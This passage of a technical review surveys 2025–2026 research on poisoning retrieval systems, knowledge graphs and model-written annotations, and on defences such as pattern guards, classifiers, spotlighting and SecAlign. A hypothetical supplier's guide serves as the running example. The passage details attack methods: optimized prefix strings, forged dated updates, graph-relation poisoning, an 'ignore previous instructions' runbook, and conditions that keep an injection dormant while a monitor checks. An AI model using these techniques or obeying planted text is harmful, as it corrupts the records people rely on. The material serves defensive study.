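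### An attack that changes only captions

Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, tested an attack on the descriptive text attached to a record. The systems they tested answered questions using a collection of captioned images. The attacker couldn't alter the images but could attach one false caption for each target question. A language model drafted captions containing a wrong answer, and the researchers kept the draft closest to the question among those that still fitted the image.

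In one collection, where the system retrieved one image per question, three of the four retrievers returned the falsely captioned entry for 38% to 44% of questions. The fourth returned it for 87%, but had found the correct image only 15% of the time before the attack. In a second collection, where the system retrieved two images, three retrievers included the false caption in their results for 89% to 94% of questions, and the fourth did so for 11%.

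Edemacu and Shokri also report that between 24% and 92% of final answers, depending on the set-up, repeated something from the false caption. This measure probably overstates the attack's effect on answers. In one set-up, 25% of answers counted as successes although the retriever had returned the false caption for only 11% of questions.

Rewording the questions made little difference to the attack. Comparing each caption's embedding with the image's didn't help either, because the researchers had chosen captions that passed such a check. A pipeline that compares a summary's embedding with its chunk's might have the same problem, since adding the word "approved" to an accurate summary would probably leave the two embeddings close together.

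The captions serve the same purpose in search as annotations, but the attacker wrote them directly. A supplier attacking through the guide would first have to get the annotator to write the false text. The results don't cover that step, which is one of those where the attack could fail.

### Getting planted text into the results

Most experiments on hostile retrieval use raw passages without model-written annotations. In January 2026, Chang, Bao and colleagues tested whether text carrying an injected instruction would reach the top five results (*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*). They used 100 questions from each of 11 public collections and planted one hostile text per question. Without any preparation, these texts never appeared in the top five.

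The researchers then added a short string to the front of the instruction to make its embedding resemble the question's. They began with thousands of random strings, kept the best-scoring 20%, and generated new ones from the tokens those strings had in common. After 30 rounds, strings of at most ten tokens brought the hostile text into the top five almost every time in most collections. Two harder collections needed about 15 tokens for success rates that typically exceeded 80%. Finding a string for one question cost about $0.21 with OpenAI's embedding model.

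The attacker doesn't need to know what else is in the knowledge base, but does need access to the embedding model it uses or a similar one. A string made with one small Qwen model, for example, succeeded only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model. The attack was also harder when a collection already held many texts relevant to the question. Chang and colleagues didn't test it against rerankers or against searches that combine embeddings with BM25.

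An annotator could make this attack harder or easier. Contextual Retrieval would put an annotation of 50 to 100 tokens before the attacker's string. In Chang's tests, moving a string from the beginning of the text to position 20 cut its success against OpenAI's embeddings from 80% to nearly zero, so an uncorrupted annotation might protect some systems by accident. The attack still worked more than half the time against most other models, and an attacker could design the string for a later position.

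A summary or generated question in ordinary prose could have the same effect as the string if it resembles what employees ask. The attacker wouldn't need to know the embedding model, and the record wouldn't contain a suspicious string. The experiments didn't include this kind of attack.

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval (2026)* reports that splitting documents into chunks often breaks up or dilutes hostile text designed to work as a whole, and proposes an attack that accounts for this. An attacker who can influence a document-level annotation avoids the problem if the pipeline copies that annotation intact to every chunk.

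### How the search set-up affects exposure

Pereira, Maia and colleagues also studied only raw passages in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (June 2026). Across 432 RAG configurations, they compared the effects of the collection, retriever, number of results, number of databases, chunk size, chunk overlap and answering model. For each question, they planted a passage that began with the question and a false answer, written in the style of an encyclopedia.

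BM25 returned the planted passage more often than their other two retrievers. Averaged over the other choices, a retriever using embeddings returned it in about 4 percentage points fewer searches, and one that follows links between documents in 17 points fewer. The attack probably accounts for part of the difference, because the planted passage repeats the question and BM25 scores passages by the words they share with it. A generated question stored in a BM25 index might have a similar advantage, but Pereira and colleagues didn't test one.

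Retrieving five results instead of two increased the chance of including the planted passage by about 9 percentage points. The choice of answering model had a larger effect on the final answer. The attack success rate was about 17 percentage points higher with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b than with Llama 4 Scout. Adding a second, clean copy of the database made attacks less successful, while poisoning both copies made them more successful. The study duplicated whole passages, but the result could matter for a system that stores a document's summary as a separate record, because a false claim could then fill two places in the results.

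Chunk size had little effect in Pereira and colleagues' tests, which seems to contradict *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. This is probably because they planted single paragraphs and tested only chunks of 512 and 768 tokens. A paragraph would usually fit inside a chunk of either size, so the splitter would rarely have divided the planted text.

### How a wrong label removes a document

Changes to an embedding usually move a record up or down the ranking, but a wrong label can exclude it from a filtered search, even if the record contains the exact answer. Asking for more results or rewording the question won't retrieve it while the filter is on.

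For comparison, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, tried to hide raw documents by adding ten tokens to each, without knowing the questions or the retriever. With six of seven retrievers, the share of relevant documents in the top 25 fell by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points. A reranker can't restore a document that the first search has dropped, and the attack still reduced the quality of the results in 23 of 24 comparisons with rerankers. But most of the findable documents remained findable, whereas a filter excludes every document with the wrong label.

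A supplier that wants to hide its report of a security breach could try to get the annotator to give the report a low reliability score or an unrelated topic. Searches filtered by reliability or topic could then leave it out, and the results page does not show employees that a document is missing. Searches without these filters could still find the report, so the damage depends on how often employees use filters, or whether the software applies them automatically.

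Combining filters also makes a search miss more documents because of accidental labeling errors. If each of four labels is wrong for 3% of documents, and the errors are independent, a search that requires all four labels to match will miss 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%, of the documents it should find.

### How a wrong label promotes a document

Suppose the supplier's guide ranks 40th in the whole library for a question, and a wrong label moves it into a category that holds 2% of the documents. If the 39 documents ranked above it are spread evenly across the library, an average of 39 × 0.02 = 0.78 of them will be in that category. In a search limited to the category, the guide will therefore tend to rank first or second, although its text and embedding haven't changed. If each of the 39 independently has a 2% chance of being in the category, the guide has a 45% chance of ranking first.

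The better matches often won't be spread evenly across document types. If the question is about cancellation and the filter selects contracts, many of the 39 better matches will probably be contracts too. If half of them are, about 20 documents will still rank above the guide.

An even spread is more plausible for a label that has little to do with the subject, such as a reliability score. A false score of 4 would then be especially useful to the supplier if the annotator rarely gave 4s. If half the documents in the library had a 4, the false score would still leave about 20 rivals ahead of the guide.

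The calculation also assumes that the software filters the library before choosing the closest matches. Yousuf and colleagues write that systems usually apply metadata filters after retrieval. If a system retrieves 20 documents and then filters them, a new label can't help a document ranked 40th, because it never reaches the filter. A wrong label can still remove one of the 20.

### Boosts for authority and recency

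Ranking boosts raise or lower a record's score without excluding it. Suppose a system adds 0.05 to a record's similarity for each point of reliability. A chunk of the supplier's guide with a similarity of 0.62 would score 0.67 with a reliability of 1 and 0.82 with a false reliability of 4. The false rating would put the chunk ahead of a better match with a similarity of 0.70 and an accurate reliability of 2, which would score 0.80.

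Dates can have a larger effect if the software weights scores by recency. If a document's weight halves each year, a four-year-old guide keeps a sixteenth of its original weight. If the annotator records today's date instead, the guide gets its full weight. A date one year in the future would double the full weight, unless the developer had set a limit.

The supplier might be able to get that date without prompt injection, by printing a new effective date on the cover every January and leaving the terms unchanged. The careful clerk would probably record the new date too.

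## How poisoned text distorts knowledge graphs and merged summaries

The annotations discussed so far each describe one document or chunk. Some systems also combine what a model extracts from many documents into shared records. A false statement in the supplier's guide can then change the company's record of something the supplier didn't write, such as the signed contract.

Companies build shared records to answer questions that no single chunk can answer. Suppose the supplier, Calder, sells an accounting program called Calder Ledger. The IT inventory lists Calder Ledger as the payroll team's software. The contract's first page puts Calder Ledger under a Master Agreement, and page 9 sets a 30-day notice period. An employee who asks how much notice the payroll team must give before changing software needs all three facts, and an ordinary search might find only one.

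### From chunks to a shared graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities (the things a text mentions) and the relations between them. In graph-based RAG, a language model builds the graph during ingestion. Microsoft's GraphRAG is a standard example, and LightRAG is a lighter open-source alternative. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's version step by step.

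A model first reads each chunk and lists the entities and relations it finds:

| Source | Extracted relation |
|---|---|
| IT inventory | Payroll team → uses → Calder Ledger |
| Contract, page 1 | Calder Ledger → falls under → Master Agreement |
| Contract, page 9 | Master Agreement → requires → 30 days' notice |

Software then merges these small graphs. If Gᵢ is the graph from chunk *i*, the whole graph is G = G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ Gₘ. The two mentions of Calder Ledger become one entity, as do the two mentions of the Master Agreement, so a path now connects the payroll team to the 30 days. Each entity and relation also has a short description, which can combine text from several documents.

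Next, an algorithm divides the graph into communities, or groups of closely connected entities, and a model writes a summary of each group. When someone asks a question, the system retrieves the relevant summaries and gives them to the answering model. Many set-ups also supply individual entities, relations and the original chunks.

Now suppose Calder uploads its guide, which falsely states that the Master Agreement requires 90 days' notice. The merged entity then has two notice periods, and the group summary might include both, only one, or a combined range of "30 to 90 days". An employee sees one fluent paragraph about the company's dealings with Calder, drawn from the inventory, the contract and the guide. Unlike a summary of a single document, it may not show whose document each claim came from.

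### Why ordinary poisoned passages work less well

Passages written to poison ordinary RAG lose some of their effect when the system builds a graph. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, planted passages of the kind that Zou and colleagues used in *PoisonedRAG*, five per question, and counted wrong answers to about 300 questions on each subject:

| Subject | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
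|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

Liang and colleagues offer two explanations. The extracting model may leave out a planted claim, particularly when the claim appears alongside true text on the same subject. A claim that does enter the graph tends to have few connections, and GraphRAG favours relations whose entities have many. For example, the Master Agreement would link to dozens of clauses, while an invented document would link to only one or two.

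The real gap may be smaller than the one in the table. Any wrong answer counted as a successful attack, even if the system would have given one without the attack. The researchers also wrote questions by following paths through GraphRAG's own graph, and ordinary RAG may be worse at such questions. The passages still worked against GraphRAG more than half the time.

In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a larger drop, of up to 80%, when they moved ordinary poisoning attacks to GraphRAG. They also argue that a plain injected command, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, disappears during extraction because it contains no meaningful entities or relations.

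That wouldn't necessarily stop the stored instruction described earlier, which sent renewal questions to the supplier's sales desk. "Renewal questions go to the sales desk" connects two entities, so a model could extract it like any other fact. The answering model can also receive a command in an original chunk. In the GraphRAG setup that Liang and colleagues tested, original chunks could take up half the space for retrieved material.

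### One false relation behind several questions

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack for graphs, called GragPoison, which targets relations that several questions depend on. In the Calder graph, questions about notice, liability and price rises all pass through the relation between Calder Ledger and the Master Agreement. Calder's guide could claim that the software now falls under Calder's own Partner Terms:

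- Before: Payroll team → Calder Ledger → Master Agreement → 30 days' notice
- After: Payroll team → Calder Ledger → Partner Terms → 90 days' notice

Questions about liability and price rises would then lead to the Partner Terms as well, although the guide changed only one relation.

The attacker can't see the graph, so a language model infers which relations each target question probably depends on. The attack picks the relation that covers the most questions, then repeats with the remaining questions until none are left. For each chosen relation, the model writes three versions of a false replacement and five supporting statements. The supporting statements connect the new entity to others, such as a renewal date or a support desk, so that GraphRAG ranks it as highly as a well-established one.

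With GPT-4o writing the text, GragPoison succeeded against GraphRAG on 89.2% of the general-knowledge questions, 76.1% of the geography questions, 75.8% of the medical questions and 96.4% of the cybersecurity questions. These rates are 17 to 32 percentage points higher than those for the ordinary poisoned passages. Each planted relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average, so the attack also needed less text. The paper claims a 68% reduction in text per question, but the reduction in its GPT-4o results is only 16% to 32%.

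The supporting statements contributed most of the attack's strength. Adding three of them to text that had none raised the success rate by 40% to 60%. Among the details of wording, dates mattered most. When the planted text was not presented as describing a later change, the success rate fell by 18 percentage points on average. Leaving out a reason for the change lowered it by 12 points, and leaving out an explicit denial of the old relation lowered it by 7.

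GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, built these graphs, which were small, with about 1,900 to 2,700 entities each. A company library could be far larger, but size alone may not protect it. The attack's success rate fell only from 92.5% to 89.2% when the researchers used all of the general-knowledge collection instead of a quarter of it.

Rewording the questions barely affected GragPoison, but trust ratings worked much better. The researchers added a sentence to each passage rating its trustworthiness, with 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. The attack's success rate on the general-knowledge questions fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. However, the researchers assigned these ratings knowing which passages they had planted. In the supplier library, the annotator assigns the reliability scores, so if a guide wrongly received a 4, that rating would carry over into the graph.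 A rating based on who uploaded the document would be harder for the supplier to influence.

### Forged updates

Chen and colleagues' attack, KEPo, relies on the idea that facts change. The attacker asks the system a question to learn its current answer, then invents a dated series of events that leads from that answer to a false one. For example, Calder's guide might include a timeline in which the Master Agreement set a 30-day notice period in 2023, a review found it too short, and both companies agreed to 90 days this year.

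The researchers explain the effect with conditional perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds text *Y* after reading text *X*:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to *Y*, and |Y| is its length in tokens. A bare claim of 90 days is surprising beside a contract that sets 30. A history makes each new statement easier to predict from the last, so average surprise falls.

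Part of that fall comes from length alone. If the invented history doubles the number of tokens and leaves the total probability unchanged, a perplexity of 16 becomes 4. Chen and colleagues argue that the history also makes the text more probable, but lower perplexity doesn't by itself show that the model will treat the final claim as true.

Better evidence that models accept forged updates as real comes from Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (November 2026). The thesis tests a LightRAG system built on official guidance for UK building regulations. In three cases, a planted notice claimed that a 2026 amendment had changed a value, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. All 18 answers repeated the false value and presented it as current.

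Scoring software marked many of those answers correct because they still contained the true value. A typical answer gave the true stair width of 800 mm and then added that the amendment had raised it to 900 mm. A company that tests its system by searching answers for the right number would miss these errors.

The system also mishandled genuine updates. With no attack under way, it presented a rule that hadn't yet taken effect as current in one of five test questions on each of two larger collections. Contracts and regulations do change, so a model can't simply ignore claims of a later change, but those claims should be checked against the signed amendment.

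Some AI agents also keep their memories in a graph. *ShadowMerge* (2026) presents an attack that poisons this kind of memory through conflicting relations.

### Changing a few words in trusted text

GragPoison and KEPo add new text, but Wen and colleagues changed words in text the system already trusted. Anyone who can edit a Wikipedia page or a company wiki can do this. They tested two attacks, each on systems that held a single long text.

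The targeted attack changes the answer to a chosen question. It identifies the entity the question is about, then scores each group that contains it:

V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L).

Here *D* is the number of connections the entity has within the group, *C* measures how often the shortest paths between other entities pass through it, and *L* is the length of the group's summary. The Master Agreement would score highly, because the path from the payroll team to the notice period passes through it. Length has less influence, since increasing the summary from 200 to 2,000 tokens lowers the score by only about 30%.

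The attack then collects the passages about the entity and its immediate neighbours. It ranks them by importance in the graph, similarity to the question and emotional tone, and GPT-4o rewrites the top few. In the Calder example, a rewrite might limit the 30-day notice period to the first year. The entities would stay the same, but the relation between the Master Agreement and its notice period would be false, and the group summary would probably repeat the error.

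This attack succeeded on 93.1% of questions about *The Little Prince*. For two Wikipedia articles on financial crises, the success rates were 89.5% and 91.2%. The attack succeeded 55.8% of the time with one rewritten passage, 81.3% with two, and 91.2% with three.

Wen and colleagues highlight an attack that changed only 48 of the book's 94,496 words. That was the smallest edit, and edits to the book averaged 155 words. Edits to the two Wikipedia articles averaged more than 320 words, or about 0.8% of the text. The total of 94,496 words looks high for such a short book. If it is a count of characters, the changed share would be several times larger.

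The untargeted attack makes the system worse at answering questions in general. It weakens the pronouns and phrases that tell the extractor when two mentions refer to the same thing. Suppose the contract reads, "Calder Ledger falls under the Master Agreement. It requires 30 days' notice." If someone changes the second sentence to "Such arrangements require 30 days' notice", the extractor may create a new entity called "such arrangements":

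- Before: Calder Ledger → Master Agreement → 30 days' notice
- After: Calder Ledger → Master Agreement, and separately, Such arrangements → 30 days' notice

A person would still understand the passage, but the graph no longer has a path from the payroll team to the notice period.

For each chunk, a model generates several such rewrites, and the attack keeps the one that most changes the extracted entities and relations. Wen and colleagues also wanted the rewrites to stay close in meaning to the original, but their formula, as printed, gives higher scores to rewrites that are further from it.

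Changing 60 of the 134,072 words in Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War left the graph about the same size, with 327 entities instead of 347, but only 56% of the original entities and 28% of the original relations survived. The paper doesn't compare two graphs built from the same clean text, which would also differ somewhat because a model extracts the entities and relations. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% with GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% with LightRAG. Swapping words for synonyms lowered it only to 85% on both.

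Each text had just 20 to 30 questions, and a language model judged whether the targeted attacks succeeded. All the accuracy figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests a set of 20 questions. In that case, the fall from 95% to 50% is a drop from 19 correct answers to 10. The effect is large, but the sample is too small to estimate it precisely.

The targeted attack also assumes more access than the paper states. Its attacker supposedly can't see the graph, yet the scoring formula uses the graph's connections and summaries. Someone attacking a public Wikipedia article could build a similar graph. Calder can't do this for a private library, and it can't edit the contract or the IT inventory. An employee with access to a shared company wiki would be much better placed to use either attack.

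Both attacks are hard to detect. The two detectors tested against both, one of them a language model prompted to spot poisoned text, caught at most 12% of the altered passages. Each altered sentence is fluent and plausible, and the damage appears only after the system combines the sentence with others.

### Graph poisoning and plain passages on equal terms

The studies of graph poisoning are hard to compare because they use different questions and define success differently. A thesis by He tests both approaches on the same LightRAG system, with five planted passages per question and the same scoring. An attack succeeded only if the answer gave the attacker's value and omitted every correct one, so a refusal counted as a failure. Before running any attacks, He recorded a prediction that graph poisoning would succeed more often.

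The plain passages repeated the target question and stated a false value. The graph passages made false claims about where a rule applies and attached those claims to an entity that appears in several parts of the regulations.

| Result | Plain passages | Graph passages |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the attack succeeded, of 150 | 33 | 22 |
| Answers with the correct value missing | About 61% | About 51% |
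| Wholly false relations added to the graph | 7,186 | 6,416 |

The prediction was wrong, but the result doesn't establish that plain passages work better, because the difference wasn't statistically significant after the thesis's correction. The comparison also put the graph attack at a disadvantage. To keep the conditions equal, its passages omitted wording that presented them as recent, the detail of wording that helped GragPoison most. Each question also had its own five passages, so the attack couldn't benefit from changing several answers with one relation.

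Both attacks had much lower success rates than the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported for ordinary RAG in *PoisonedRAG*. The strict definition of success probably explains part of the difference. The answering model also had more genuine evidence than in that study. With five plain passages planted, a typical answer cited about seven genuine references as well.

The two approaches are hard to separate, as the last row of the table shows. LightRAG extracts relations from every document it ingests, so the plain passages added more false relations to the graph than the passages designed for it.

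The thesis also tested plain passages with the graph switched off. On 75 targeted questions, the share of fully correct answers fell from 92% to 71%. With the graph switched on, 60% of answers to the same questions lacked the correct value. These figures suggest that the graph made the attack more damaging. However, the graph-free test ran only once per question and retrieved text differently, and He treats the graph's contribution as unknown.

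Graphs therefore resist poisoning only in a limited sense. Extraction weakens some crude attacks, and Tran and colleagues cite similar findings in their survey. But if a system also keeps its original chunks, a planted claim can reach the answering model through either the graph or the chunks. The protection is probably weakest for documents like Calder's guide, which consists largely of the named parties, agreements and terms that an extractor is designed to pull out.

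### Claims that remain after a filter blocks the document

He also tested three defences, separately and in every combination. The first kept a list of approved files with their digital fingerprints and withheld chunks from any other file. The second compared relations in the graph with a table of 145 known values. The third checked each sentence of an answer against the evidence it cited. If it couldn't confirm a sentence, it replaced the answer with advice to consult the original text.

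With the graph passages planted, each defence on its own produced these results:

| Defence | Attack success | Refusals, targeted questions | Correct answers, targeted questions | Correct answers, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Approved-file list | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Table of known values | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |

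The answer check lowered attack success mainly by refusing to answer. All three defences together reduced attack success to zero, but the system then answered only about 17% of the targeted questions correctly, far fewer than with no defence. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

The table of known values had almost no effect. It covered only about half the questions, and the graph passages made false claims about where a rule applied, so they often contained no false number to find.

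The approved-file list worked because none of the planted files were on it. Filtering by this list didn't involve checking the files' claims. Calder's guide would be on the list because the company invited suppliers to upload documents, so the filter would let it through.

Even false claims from unlisted files could get past the filter. It withheld those files' chunks, but LightRAG also gives the answering model descriptions of entities and relations, which don't record which document each claim came from. In every attack that succeeded despite the filter, the answer cited no planted chunk. For two of the questions where this happened, he captured the full prompt three times each, and the false claim was always in the descriptions and never in the chunks.

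The same gap appeared when He added a genuine 2026 amendment to the system and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment and 16 with it on the approved list. When He left the amendment off the list, so that the filter withheld its chunks, the system still answered 17 correctly. The amendment's distinctive wording had reached the answering model through the graph descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where He could check.

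Someone with access to the company's server could also alter these shared records directly. *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) points out that typical systems store group summaries in plain files, with no separate check that they are intact. Calder doesn't have that access but doesn't need it, because the model writes the guide's claims into the shared records during ingestion.

Even if the company later hid the guide's chunks from search, the graph's description of the Master Agreement could still give 90 days until someone rebuilt that part.

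## Filters, warnings and model training as defences

Once the annotator has read the supplier's guide, the guide's claims can spread into summaries, filters and shared records. A company can try to stop a hostile guide earlier by screening it, by warning the annotator about it in the prompt, or by choosing a model whose developer has trained it to ignore instructions inside documents. These defences are easy to add because they don't change the pipeline's structure. However, they all target instructions, so they may help against a guide that contains an instruction to return a 4, but they do little about one that gives the wrong notice period.

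### A guard that checks for known phrases

The simplest filter rejects any new document that matches a list of text patterns. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriFleetRCA*, tested such a filter in an assistant that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines. The assistant reads logs and runbooks (engineers' guides to handling faults). Many people can edit a company's runbooks, so an attacker could change one without touching the model.

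Patel and colleagues planted a runbook that told the model (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct) to ignore its previous instructions and delete a namespace, the part of the cluster that holds an application. The guard rejected the runbook in all 80 analyses that used it. In the 20 analyses without the guard, the runbook always reached the model, but the model never recommended the deletion, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the guard prevented nothing in this test.

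The 80 rejections count as one result, because the guard applied the same patterns to the same file each time. The patterns also closely matched this attack's conspicuous wording. The researchers expect that a subtler runbook, which merely described recreating the namespace as standard practice, would get past the guard.

The 20 analyses without the guard are only mildly reassuring. Even if they were independent trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 14% and still be compatible with zero successes. The model also had error messages and logs that contradicted the runbook, whereas an annotator often has only the guide.

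A pattern guard is still worth having because it costs almost nothing and would catch the crude instructions that some job applicants paste into résumés. But it would also reject the company's own security training slides if they quoted a prompt injection.

### A detector tested on Swedish public documents

A classifier can catch wording that nobody put on a list. It is usually a small language model trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text, and it estimates the probability that a new text is an attack. Källman and Sjödahl (2026) tested one for SVEA, AI Sweden's assistant for public-sector workers, in their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation*.

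They added prompt injections from an existing dataset to real documents from two sources. One collection, from the Swedish government, had about 16,800 chunks and received 300 injections. The other, from the country's media authority, had about 5,500 chunks and received 92. The classifier read every chunk:

| Result | Government | Media authority |
|---|---|---|
| Injections caught | 64% | 79% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 1.0% | 10.1% |
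| Flagged chunks that were injections | 55% | 12% |

Injections made up less than 2% of the chunks in both collections, but the false-alarm rate was ten times higher for the media authority. The classifier found 73 injections there but also flagged roughly 550 harmless chunks. Källman and Sjödahl suggest that the media authority's shorter chunks were harder to judge. A company can't assume that a false-alarm rate measured on other people's documents will hold for its own.

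The classifier was also unsuited to Swedish, so the researchers translated every chunk into English first, which may have caused some of the errors. Without translation, an injection written in Swedish might get past the detector and still affect the annotator.

Källman and Sjödahl also tried to find injections by looking for chunks with unusual embeddings. In the government collection, the Isolation Forest algorithm flagged 23% of the injections and 21% of the harmless chunks, so it did little better than picking chunks at random. The researchers had even tuned it using their knowledge of which chunks they had planted.

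When Isolation Forest selected which chunks the classifier read, processing time fell from 35 minutes to about 7, but the share of injections caught also fell, from 64% to 13%. The thesis recommends combining the two kinds of method, partly for speed. For prompt injection, the time saved doesn't seem worth the missed injections, because 35 minutes is not long for 17,000 chunks.

False alarms also accumulate when a detector screens a long document chunk by chunk. If it wrongly flags 1% of chunks, and its errors are independent, a harmless guide with 20 chunks has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of triggering at least one alarm. At the media authority's rate, the chance would be 88%. Errors within one document probably cluster, which would make the true figures lower.

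### Why most flagged documents may be harmless

Suppose a company has a better detector, which catches 90% of hostile documents and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. If π is the share of documents that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged documents that are really hostile is

P(hostile | flagged) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

In a library of 100,000 documents, the result depends heavily on how many are hostile:

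| Hostile documents | Caught | Harmless documents flagged | Total flagged | Share that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 900 | 990 | 1,890 | 48% |
| 10 (0.01%) | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 | 0.9% |

The detector is the same in both rows. A prevalence of 1% is close to the rate of hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found in résumés, but the rate in a company library could be far lower. If it is 0.01% and a reviewer spends five minutes on each flagged document, the company pays for 84 hours of review to find nine attacks. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or nine in every 100,000 harmless documents, for half of the flagged documents to be hostile at that prevalence.

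A reviewer who has seen a hundred false alarms in a row may also start approving documents without reading them, and the detector's 90% would then offer little protection.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If it rejects every flagged document, the library loses about 1,000 harmless ones. The software could instead store a flagged document but leave its reliability score blank until someone has checked the document. Searches that don't depend on the score could still find it.

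### Marking document text in the prompt

A detector screens the guide before the annotator reads it. Another option is to let the guide through but make it clearer to the annotator which text comes from the developer. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Attacker Moves Second* that early attempts only added a line to the prompt, such as "browsing: disable", and attackers responded with "browsing: enable".

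Spotlighting, a more developed method from 2024, separates trusted text from untrusted text with special delimiters and tells the model how to treat each. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the developer's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the real task last. For the supplier's guide, a developer could put delimiters around the document, tell the model that everything inside them is material to describe, and then ask again for the five annotations.

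Such prompts can greatly reduce the success of simple attacks. Far fewer attacks succeeded against Indeed's best arrangement, which used similar tags and warnings, than against its worst. When Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting and sandwiching on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for models that use software tools, the benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

But the delimiters are only text, and an annotator has to use what is inside them. Suppose the enclosed text includes a claim that the buyer has changed its definition of a reliable document. The delimiters correctly mark the claim as the supplier's text, but the annotator may still treat it as a relevant fact.

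### Training models to give documents less authority

Model developers can also train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text in a prompt, usually with the developer's instructions first, the user's next, and documents or tool results last. Training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked source when two conflict.

StruQ and SecAlign, two research methods from the University of California, Berkeley and its collaborators, train models on prompts with instructions planted in the data. SecAlign uses preference training. Each example pairs two replies to the same prompt, one that does the original task and one that follows the planted instruction, and training makes the first more probable relative to the second. AgentDojo's ready-made attacks reportedly succeeded only 2% of the time against a later version, Meta SecAlign.

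Training a model to ignore planted instructions changes how it tends to respond, but data and instructions still reach it through the same channel. The model can therefore learn to ignore the kinds of planted instruction it saw in training and still follow one that looks different. Developers can train it on more kinds of attack, but an attacker only needs to find one they left out.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

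The low success rates above come from fixed attacks, which the researchers wrote without knowing the defence. A real attacker can revise an attack after seeing how it performs. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted in this way. Some of the 12 protect against harmful requests from users rather than hostile documents.

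Their automated attacks run in a loop. A model proposes several hostile texts, software tries them on the defended system and scores the results, and the scores guide the next set of proposals. In one version, the attacking model's weights also change as it learns which texts work. The researchers also ran a competition for human attackers, with more than 500 participants.

| Defence | Type | Success rate of adapted attacks |
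|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | All tested cases |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| PromptGuard, Protect AI, Model Armor | Detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because they used different tasks and attacks for different defences.

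Attacks that got past the defensive prompts often presented the attacker's request as a necessary step in the user's own task, such as a credential check. Repeating the user's task doesn't help much against these attacks, because the model processes the request as part of that task. Successful attacks on StruQ often imitated a system message.

The attacks on detectors used ordinary office prose. One claimed that company policy required employees to log a rescheduled meeting by deleting a temporary file. Nothing in it told the model to ignore its instructions. A detector could learn to flag such sentences, but its false-alarm rate would also rise, because a contract guide is full of statements about what policy requires.

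The attack on the detector DataSentinel is the one most similar to an attack on annotation. DataSentinel gives a model the document and asks it to ignore the text and repeat a secret word. If the model doesn't repeat the word, DataSentinel treats the document as hostile. Nasr and colleagues had a target model classify the sentiment of a text, then added a prefix that made it classify the text as spam or normal instead. The prefix redefined the labels without openly telling the model to abandon its task. DataSentinel missed the attack every time, and the model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. A guide that redefines "reliable" could affect a score in much the same way.

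Another defence in the study, MELON, runs the system a second time with a harmless request to summarise the material, and checks whether the model still takes the same action. Attackers who knew this added a line telling the model to ignore their instruction if it was only summarising, and their attacks succeeded 95% of the time. A stored prompt injection could use the same condition to stay inactive during annotation.

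Many of these attacks had help that a supplier might lack. The attacks on detectors, for example, used the detector's confidence score after each attempt. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a single defence is so easy to evade because attackers have this kind of access. Even with limited feedback, though, human attackers in the competition beat every defence they faced, so withholding the score would slow an attacker but not necessarily stop one.

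Later studies had similar results. *PIArena* (2026) reports that defences that do well on one benchmark often fail on others, and that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones against nearly all of them. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail was ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery, which allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such code can find a known secret in a reply but can't judge whether a guide deserves its score of 4.

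### How well the newest models resist

The models in *The Attacker Moves Second* are now at least a year old, and developers have trained newer ones against many more attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks people wrote for a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. This fits the Wharton study, where simple instructions barely changed most of the newer models' grades.

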